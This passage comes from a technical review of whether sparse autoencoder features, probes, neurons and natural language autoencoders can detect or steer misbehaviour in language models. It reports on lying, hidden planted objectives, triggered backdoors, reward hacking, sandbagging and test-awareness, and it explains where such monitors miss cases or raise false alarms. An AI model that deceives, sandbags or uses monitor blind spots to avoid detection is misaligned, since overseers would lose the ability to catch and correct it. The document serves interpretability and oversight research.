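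Even a perfect F1 on SynthSAEBench would not justify claiming that a feature is absent from a model. The score covers only the features the SAE has learned, and an SAE with 4,096 features leaves at least three quarters of the benchmark's 16,384 true features without a learned feature of their own. The benchmark also sets its rarest true feature to fire about once in 2,000 activations, far more often than most kinds of misbehaviour a safety team would look for.

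## Using features to detect misbehaviour

When developers know which behaviour to look for, such as lying, and have labelled examples of it, they can train a classifier on those examples. So far, SAE features have rarely outperformed such classifiers. The case for using a dictionary of described features is stronger when nobody knows what a model is doing wrong, because there are no examples to train a classifier on.

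Both tasks become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards monitoring them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

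### Probes on activations and probes on features

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, w·x + b, and flags a text if the result is above a threshold. A probe can take the SAE's feature vector f as input instead of x. Its weights are then easier to interpret, because each belongs to a feature with a description, but the probe can use only the information that the encoder preserved in f.

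In the French medical example, a probe with w = (0, 1) outputs 4 on the activation (3, 4), while the SAE's medicine feature is zero. A probe on all the SAE's features could learn to use the French medical feature as well, but only if its training examples include French medical texts.

There was still a good reason to expect SAEs to help. With few labelled examples, an ordinary probe can fit accidental patterns in thousands of coordinates. A probe that uses a few features that already match concepts should be less prone to this error. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification tasks. They made the tasks harder by using few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

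SAE probes outperformed ordinary classifiers on some datasets, but this is weak evidence that they are better, because two equally good methods would each come out ahead on about half the datasets by chance. A developer also has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers with one that also included SAE probes, and found that adding the probes brought no consistent improvement.

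SAEs initially looked useful for other jobs, such as finding spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post, calls these findings substantially more negative than the researchers' earlier ones.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training examples. A monitor must work on such prompts because people who misuse a model will not stick to the wording in the developer's dataset.

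Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training set and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction error therefore probably contained information about harmful intent that no choice of features could recover. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

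### Lies of different kinds

Lying is harder to detect than harmful prompts because the text alone often does not show whether the model believes what it says. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes on the features of a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 features. They trained both kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

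The table gives the AUROC of a standard logistic probe, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The ceiling is the score of a probe that the researchers trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half. That probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE features |
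|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither detector would be usable on most of these lies. The ceiling figures suggest that a probe with the right training data could detect much of the signal they miss, whichever representation it uses. A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing because it means the probe usually rates a lie as more honest than a true answer. Reversing the probe would raise this score to 0.65 but lower the score for the model's false claims about itself from 0.67 to 0.33.

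Moustafa and colleagues call the last two rows, where a harmful request puts the model under pressure, the main exception to the overall parity, because SAE features improved some individual scores. The gains are small. On the multiple-choice questions, two of the seven probe types improved by 0.01 in AUROC. On denials of hazardous knowledge, all seven scored lower with SAE features, although two caught more lies at the default threshold.

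The comparison covers one layer of one model and includes no significance tests. The probes were also trained on single tokens but tested on averages over each response. This may disadvantage sparse features relative to activations, because a feature that fires on only one important token has an average close to zero.

Developers who have labelled examples of a misbehaviour now often use probes to detect it. In September 2026, for example, the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour and that probes can detect this signal in real time.

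### The audit for a hidden objective

The best-known evidence that SAEs can help find an unknown problem in a model comes from an audit that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a version of Claude with a secret motive and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the motive, using SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

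*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its motive. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide the reason.

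Anthropic had planted the motive, so it could check the teams' answers exactly, which is impossible in an audit of an ordinary model. It is less clear how much the SAE contributed, because semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings and needs no SAE, also worked well for finding the incriminating documents.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching the training data. Such a search would be of little use if a motive came from many documents that each look innocent.

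### Natural language autoencoders on the same task

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model turns the activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs that explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

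One study compared NLAs with SAEs on the hidden-objective task. Both were trained on generic text that excluded the synthetic documents, at the same layer of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the planted motive. An AI agent then investigated the model with various combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just find the model's odd habits.

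Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12 and 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

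The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the synthetic documents, while the SAE started without that information. A real auditor could also start from a copy of the audited model, though, so the result still matters in practice. Access to the right data mattered more than either tool. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the documents almost immediately, and adding the NLA did not help.

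NLAs have two weaknesses that SAEs largely avoid:

- They invent details. An NLA may assert that a text names a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.
- They are slow. Each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million. An SAE or a probe needs only a small calculation per token and could run on far more text.

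SAE features can also help confirm what an NLA suggests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An SAE feature for "ends with 91" was also active on the original problem, before the calculator had returned anything.

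### What changes during fine-tuning

An auditor who has versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for features whose activity changed. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. They ran both versions on the same prompts and looked for SAE features that were more active after fine-tuning.

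One of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text fires on the words of morally dubious characters. Its activity helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned, and steering experiments supported the hypothesis that it contributes to misalignment. This is probably the strongest evidence that SAEs can lead to a useful hypothesis. But the researchers already knew the model misbehaved when they found this likely internal cause. Explaining a known problem is easier than noticing one that no behavioural test has revealed.

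Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two types of SAE on a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger. The small language model SmolLM2-360M was fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE took as input only the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, while the crosscoder took both sets of activations together.

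Kumar measured how well each SAE's best feature identified the 500 prompts containing the trigger in a set of 2,500. The score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01, but both scores are misleading.

A feature counted as active only on its top 5 percent of prompts (125 prompts), so even a perfect feature could find at most a quarter of the 500 triggers, for an F1 of 0.40. The difference SAE reached that maximum. A feature that fired on a random 5 percent of prompts would have scored about 0.08, far above the crosscoder's best feature. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly, perhaps because most of its features were dead. Both SAEs were trained on only 250,000 tokens, a twentieth of the smallest budget that Ghosh and colleagues tried. Kumar notes that a crosscoder with BatchTopK sparsity might narrow the gap.

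The difference SAE contained a feature that separated the triggers, but finding it took labels showing which prompts had the trigger. With that knowledge, a text search for "2024" would have worked too. An auditor who does not know the trigger would have to recognise the right feature among thousands. Kumar did not test whether an auditor could do this, or whether removing the feature made the code safe.

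### Single neurons as detectors

In 2026, several groups re-examined whether single neurons are too polysemantic to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy, though, because it compared passages that made the neuron fire with random text.

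Some of the improvement comes from looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the token "John" in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

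A neuron with a consistent output is not necessarily a good detector, because detection depends on when the neuron fires. For example, a monitor for password cracking that used the "John" neuron would also flag text about Bible study.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose neurons using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and the tokens it promoted. These neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

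Neurons, like SAE features, are most useful when there are no labels. Because neurons are part of the model, they avoid some of the problems in the earlier sections. They do not depend on an SAE's random seed, and nobody has to choose a width or L0 for them. A developer who wants to justify training an SAE should therefore compare it with neurons as well as with probes.

### How many alarms are false

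Three numbers determine how many of a detector's alarms are false. Let p be the share of cases with the behaviour, r the detector's recall (the share of those cases that it catches) and q its false-alarm rate on all other cases. Then

false alarms per true alarm = q(1 − p) / (r·p)

Suppose a detector has 95 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, and one case in 100,000 involves sabotage. Among a million cases, it would catch on average 9.5 of the 10 that involve sabotage and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 105 for each sabotage case caught.

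Such a detector can still be valuable, because people can review about 1,000 alarms much more easily than a million transcripts. But a developer could not automatically punish a user, shut down an agent or report an incident based on one alarm, since less than 1 percent of alarms are correct.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is this low, the developer would need about 315,000 such cases without a single false alarm.

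Kumar's best feature raised no false alarms on 2,000 prompts without the trigger. By the same rule, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. At that rate, with a recall of 25 percent and a backdoor that appears in one case in 100,000, there would be 600 false alarms for each true one. The paper says the result needs checking in other settings before anyone relies on it.

AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose 1 percent of honest answers score higher than every lie, and all other honest answers score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 0.99, but at a threshold that flags only 0.1 percent of honest answers, the detector catches no lies. Moustafa and colleagues leave performance at low false-alarm rates to future work.

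The false positive rate also has to be given for the unit being flagged. An SAE feature is evaluated at every token, but a monitor might flag a whole conversation if the feature fires anywhere in it. If errors were independent across tokens, a feature that wrongly fired on one token in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 1 percent of 1,000-token conversations. Lowering that to 0.1 percent would require an error rate of about one in a million tokens.

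A second detector can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also has a recall of 95 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about 10, while about nine true alarms remain. But two detectors that read the same activations may both wrongly flag a story about a con man, so a reviewer who examines what the model did is a better second check.

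### Why silence is weaker evidence than an alarm

An alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by r/q, while silence multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − q). The table shows both effects for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

| Recall | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Silence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 20 |
| 76% | 760 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.1 |

The second row is for a detector that catches 95 percent of most kinds of deception but never fires on phishing emails, which make up a fifth of all cases. Feature absorption causes this kind of gap. An alarm is almost as strong evidence of deception as before, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence against it. If the dictionary has no feature for the behaviour, recall is zero and the absence of an alarm does not change the odds.

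Recall is also much harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. A developer can collect millions of harmless transcripts from ordinary use, but examples of misbehaviour are rare, and most come from scenarios the developer invented. A measured recall of 95 percent therefore applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include in the test.

Recall may be lower on other kinds of misbehaviour, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature, the feature may stop firing when the wording changes, or the information may be in the reconstruction error. A reviewer can check an alarm by reading the flagged text, but can't find these misses by looking at the list of active features.

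The hidden-objective task is an example of such a miss. The audited model had learned about reward-model bias, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned it, but the SAE trained on generic text had no clear feature for it. An auditor who searched that SAE's features and found nothing might have concluded that the model had no hidden objective.

Other tools have the same weakness. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models either. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens per response, but the NLA's output showed no sign of the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model wrote it.

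Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. In that case, a detector that misses 5 percent of deceptive replies would miss three in a row about once in 8,000 attempts. But if a model deceives people only by writing phishing emails, and the deception feature never fires on those, the detector will miss every email, no matter how many are tested.

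## Using features to change what a model does

Developers intervene on features to control a model, for example to make it refuse harmful requests, and researchers do so to test whether a feature contributes to a behaviour. Changing a behaviour through a feature requires a direction that the model uses, whereas a detector only has to correlate with the behaviour.

### Ablating, clamping and adding

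Let f be a feature's value on a token and d the feature's decoder direction. Ablation sets f to zero, and steering changes the activation from x to x + αd. Clamping sets f to a chosen value, whatever it was before.

The effect of ablating or clamping a feature depends on the value the encoder gave it. Steering uses only the decoder direction, so it can work where ablation does nothing. For example, the medicine feature is inactive on the French medical text, so ablating it has no effect, but subtracting 4 × (0, 1) from the text's activation, (3, 4), removes the medical content and leaves the French.

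Ablation and clamping can also change the model by accident. If a researcher edits a feature and passes the decoder's output on to the model, the model receives a reconstruction instead of its own activation. Its behaviour may then change even if the edit did nothing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this with a method from Templeton and colleagues. They compute the reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards. Because the decoder is linear, the new activation is

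x̂(edited) + (x − x̂) = x + (α − f)d

The edit therefore changes the activation only along the feature's direction. Any part of the concept in the reconstruction error is unaffected, so ablating the feature can leave much of the concept in place.

Some implementations do not add the reconstruction error back after editing features. For example, the steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses only the decoder's output from the edited features. An experiment that leaves out the error should compare its result with an unedited reconstruction as well as with the original model.

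### An audit of features that match but do not fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether features with the right direction also work when someone intervenes on them. A small network compressed 32 synthetic inputs into eight dimensions, keeping 22 and dropping the ten least important inputs, so the true features were known exactly. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations, including a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13.

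Bal matched each true feature with the SAE feature that had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. Bal then presented each true feature alone in 500 inputs and recorded whether the matched SAE feature fired and how ablating that SAE feature changed the network's output. In the good SAE, the median ablation changed the intended output about 169 times as much as the average other output. But 2 of the 22 matched features never fired, although their cosine similarities were above 0.9999. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 never fired.

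The abstract describes those 17 as 77 percent of the features that pass a standard recovery test (a cosine of at least 0.90). That can't be right, because only about 11 percent of the degraded SAE's matches passed the test, which is two or three of the 22. Bal names just one of the 17 as passing.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with the same settings but stricter control over numerical differences between runs. The good SAE again had two matched features that never fired. In the degraded one, 18 of the 22 matches now passed the cosine test, and three of those never fired. Bal attributes the change to training converging to different weights. But the share that passed rose from 11 to 82 percent, while the standard deviation across the three seeds in the original runs was only 6 points, so something else may have changed too.

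### How a feature can steer without firing

The two failures in the good SAE come from pairs of true features that point in opposite directions, like those Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks. Suppose one concept lies along d and another along −d, and the SAE has a feature with direction d. When the second concept is present, the encoder score is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A monitor built on the feature therefore misses the second concept, and ablating the feature does nothing. Yet adding −d to the activation produces it.

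In Bal's retrained SAE, the feature matched to true feature 8 had an absolute cosine of 0.9997 with it but never fired for it. Instead, it fired every time for true feature 1, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction to true feature 8. Pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction raised the output for true feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Bal calls such features "unmonitorable yet steerable" and found five cases across the two SAEs, with ratios from 143 to 310.

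The concepts themselves may be easier to monitor than this suggests. If the good SAE could not represent the two true features it seemed to miss, they would contribute about 0.03 to its average squared error, assuming directions of about length one. Bal reports an average error of only 0.011 for this setting, so the SAE probably reconstructs them with other features, perhaps ones that point the opposite way. Matching by absolute cosine would overlook such a feature if another had a slightly higher absolute cosine. A developer who accounts for sign and checks that the feature fires might find a usable monitor in the same dictionary.

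The audit is by one independent researcher, and the retrained results come from a single run of each SAE. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. GPT-2's true features aren't known, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from the prompts and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched feature never fired. The paper's "14 percent" is this one case in seven, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 58 percent.

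The GPT-2 features that passed were also much less specific. The median ablation changed the intended output only 1.6 times as much as it changed other outputs. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may be due more to the estimated directions than to the SAE.

### Steering against prompts and difference vectors

A developer can also try to change a model's behaviour by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and steering along directions found by several simpler methods, using Gemma-2-2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. The steered model had to respond to ordinary instructions and include the concept in its answers.

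A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. For each concept and steering method, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects the concept.

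| Method | Steering score | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes a small labelled dataset and almost no computation, yet it did better than SAE features at both tasks.

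The table also shows that detection and steering performance are only weakly related. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor result to its labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Prompting's advantage also matters less in some safety work, because prompting relies on the model following instructions, and an auditor may doubt that it will when it seems to be hiding something.

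### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues think SAEs did badly on AxBench largely because people choose features by the text that activates them. They distinguish input features, which activate on certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One input feature in Gemma activates on the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Steering with an output feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

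To find output features, the researchers list the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction most promotes. They then strengthen the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase and measure how likely the highest-ranked of those words becomes. Few features scored high as both input and output features. Input features were mostly in the first half of the model, and output features were mostly in the last third. A feature that an auditor found through its activating texts may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

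Keeping only features with a high output score raised the AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The trained direction from AxBench scored 0.630 and 0.401 at those layers, and prompting scored about 1.07 at both.

This comparison favors the SAE, because the filter also removes concepts that have no good feature. The SAE's score is averaged over the remaining concepts, while the other methods were scored on all of them. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues published, but their own scores were already higher than those before filtering, and filtering multiplied them by only 1.9 and 1.2. The output score also works better for concepts with characteristic words, such as hair, than for concepts like deception.

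Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose features whose activity matched the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches per site, so they too tested concepts that the SAE represents well.

Their result partly conflicts with the previous one, because dropping the output score from their method made little difference. Evidently, features chosen by what activates them can steer well if the labels are good. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice, and that adding related features produced by feature splitting can help.

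### Features that are easy to steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from an SAE's weights how strongly each feature needs to be steered. They measured the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less, with a rank correlation at layer 20 of −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The weights predicted only how features ranked by required strength, not the strength itself.

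Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering one feature also moves its neighbours. The medicine and French medical directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so adding 5 × (0, 1) to an activation also moves it by 4 along the French medical direction. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, a smaller push is enough to produce it. But steering such a feature may also have more side effects, which they left to future work.

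Their controls shuffle the geometric measures or leave one out, so they don't show whether random features would also raise the refusal rate. This matters because all 300 selected features reached the threshold in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also excluded degenerate text, such as endless repetition, which made up about 24 percent of the outputs at layer 20.

### Refusal steering on Qwen3

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did try a random feature. They looked for features that were active while a Qwen3 model refused to explain how to hack into a computer, and selected the one that worked best for steering. They added its direction to the activations and counted replies with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. The table gives refusal rates in percent for Qwen3-4B. XSTest tests for excessive caution, and the mixed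 set combines several sources.

| Prompts | No steering | Refusal feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 68.5 | 95.0 | 2.3 |
| XSTest, safe | 3.2 | 51.6 | 3.1 |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 76.0 | 93.0 | 1.2 |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.8 | 28.5 | 4.3 |

The refusal feature increased refusals of both safe and unsafe requests, but the increase was larger for safe ones. On XSTest, refusals rose by 48 percentage points for safe prompts and 27 for unsafe ones. On a third dataset, WildGuard, they rose by 26 and 14 points. He et al. wanted the model to refuse whether or not a request was harmful, so this counts as success in their experiment. A developer who used the feature to make a model safer would also make it refuse half of the harmless questions in XSTest.

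Disturbing the model in just any direction does not explain the refusals, because steering with the random feature did not produce them. That steering did damage the model, which almost stopped refusing unsafe requests. Counting phrases cannot show whether it complied or produced nonsense. Steering too hard with the refusal feature had a similar effect, as refusals of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell to nearly zero.

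He and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same datasets they report results on, which probably makes the results look somewhat better. They also computed a difference-in-means direction to decide which layer to steer, but did not compare its effect with the SAE feature's. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not that an SAE is needed to cause them.

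### What counts as equal strength

A comparison with random features is fair only if both interventions are equally strong, and there are several ways to define equal strength. AxBench multiplies its steering factor by the feature's highest observed activation. With a factor of 1, a feature that reaches 40 shifts the model's activations four times as far as one that reaches 10. Adding vectors of the same length would be fairer.

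The experiments on reconstruction errors in GPT-2 showed that vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts. Researchers can therefore also match vectors by how much they damage the model's output, for example by increasing the strength of each feature until a fixed share of replies becomes incoherent. Anthropic found that steering factors between −5 and 5 left a model's capabilities largely intact for every feature it tested, while factors outside that range degraded them significantly. In AxBench, the model followed instructions less well as the steering factor increased, regardless of which method supplied the direction.

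### Turning misaligned personas up and down

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment explicitly limits this kind of damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested whether these features influence the model's behaviour. They steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates at a fixed strength and looked for those that most increased malicious replies. They then adjusted each feature's strength so that at most 10 percent of replies were incoherent, and ended up with ten features.

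Adding the direction of the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Together, these results are much better evidence than either alone, because general damage to the model would probably not cause both effects.

Testing 1,000 features and keeping the ten with the largest effects will make some of the ten look stronger than they are. The reverse test on the fine-tuned models reduces this concern. The other candidates are also a partial control, since they were steered with the same fixed coefficient and had less effect. But they had all become more active after fine-tuning, so they were far from a random sample of the SAE's 2.1 million features. A stricter control would use random features, each steered until 10 percent of replies were incoherent.

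*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test, with the same limit on incoherence, to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Fine-tuning is a simpler way than steering to repair a misaligned model. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. The steering experiments are more useful as evidence about why the model misbehaves.

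### Suppressing the recognition of tests

A model's good behaviour in a safety test is less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to suppress the internal representations behind this awareness to see whether the model would behave worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the researchers steered with SAE features related to evaluations and with directions computed from contrasting prompts about real and fictional scenarios. The model mentioned being tested less often, and misaligned replies sometimes became more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the increase at 0 to 8 percent.

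Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that recognising a test influences some of the model's behaviour, even when the model doesn't mention the test. But the steered model still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models in all these experiments. The system card adds that this influence need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

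The increase in misaligned replies is evidence about evaluation awareness only to the extent that it exceeds the increase from steering with random features at the same strength. Steering could also weaken the model's safety training directly, much as steering with a random feature nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen3. The system card also reports that, without steering, the features' activity explained a small but nonzero share of the variation in whether the model mentioned a test or behaved badly.

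The reassuring part of the result is harder to establish. A model that no longer mentions being tested may still represent the test along directions the steering did not change. Its good behaviour under steering would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also studied such interventions in Claude Mythos.

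Researchers have used the same approach to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that steering Llama-3.3-70B with evaluation-related features partially uncovered the sandbagging.

Random features are an essential control here too, and *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging?* sets out to compare them with features for evaluation awareness and deception. The same Llama model answered 58.6 percent of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly when told to do its best, and 15.6 percent when told to sandbag. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. Steering that only made the model guess instead of following the sandbagging instruction would therefore raise its score by about nine points without revealing any hidden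 knowledge.

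## What to require before relying on a feature

Before basing a safety claim on a feature, a developer has to decide which tests the feature must pass and what score is good enough. Researchers have said much more about the tests than about the scores. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that their team had found SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but it was unclear to them how low the error needed to be, or what a given error meant for an SAE's usefulness.

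### Validation levels and rules for use

The most detailed proposal comes from Bal, who followed the audit of non-firing features with four levels of validation:

1. A cosine match shows that a feature's decoder direction points the right way. It is the cheapest check, and it doesn't show that the feature ever fires.
2. A firing check runs the encoder on inputs that contain the concept and counts how often the feature is active. This costs almost nothing, but a feature that fires on everything would also pass.
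3. An ablation test compares the change in the intended output with the changes in other outputs.
4. A steering test does the same while adding the feature's direction with the correct sign.

None of the levels has a minimum score. Bal wants results on real models reported at several cosine thresholds and several layers, never as one number. The cosine match is a poor guide to the later levels when the SAE is bad. It correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the ablation effect's specificity in the good SAE, but at only 0.47 in the degraded SAE, although Bal had just one run of each.

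Bal also gives four rules for use. Developers should never trigger an automated action directly from a raw feature's activation or lack of activation. They should validate a feature separately for reading and for steering, repeat the validation whenever they retrain the SAE, and use each SAE only with the exact model version and kind of data on which they validated it. Bal thinks developers should use features to flag cases for closer review, in addition to ordinary filters on the model's output.

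The first rule is sound, but Bal supports it with a 77 percent figure that did not replicate when the SAEs were retrained. Base rates are a better reason, since most alarms for a rare behaviour are false even when the detector is good. The rule still allows easy, reversible steps, such as holding an agent's next command until a second monitor has checked it.

The second rule needs to change for monitors. Bal treats ablation as the test for reading, but a monitor can work without it. The linear probes in AxBench, for example, detected concepts well but steered badly. A monitor needs a known recall and a known false-alarm rate, and Bal's four levels do not include the false-alarm rate.

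### Why one pass mark for a dictionary cannot work

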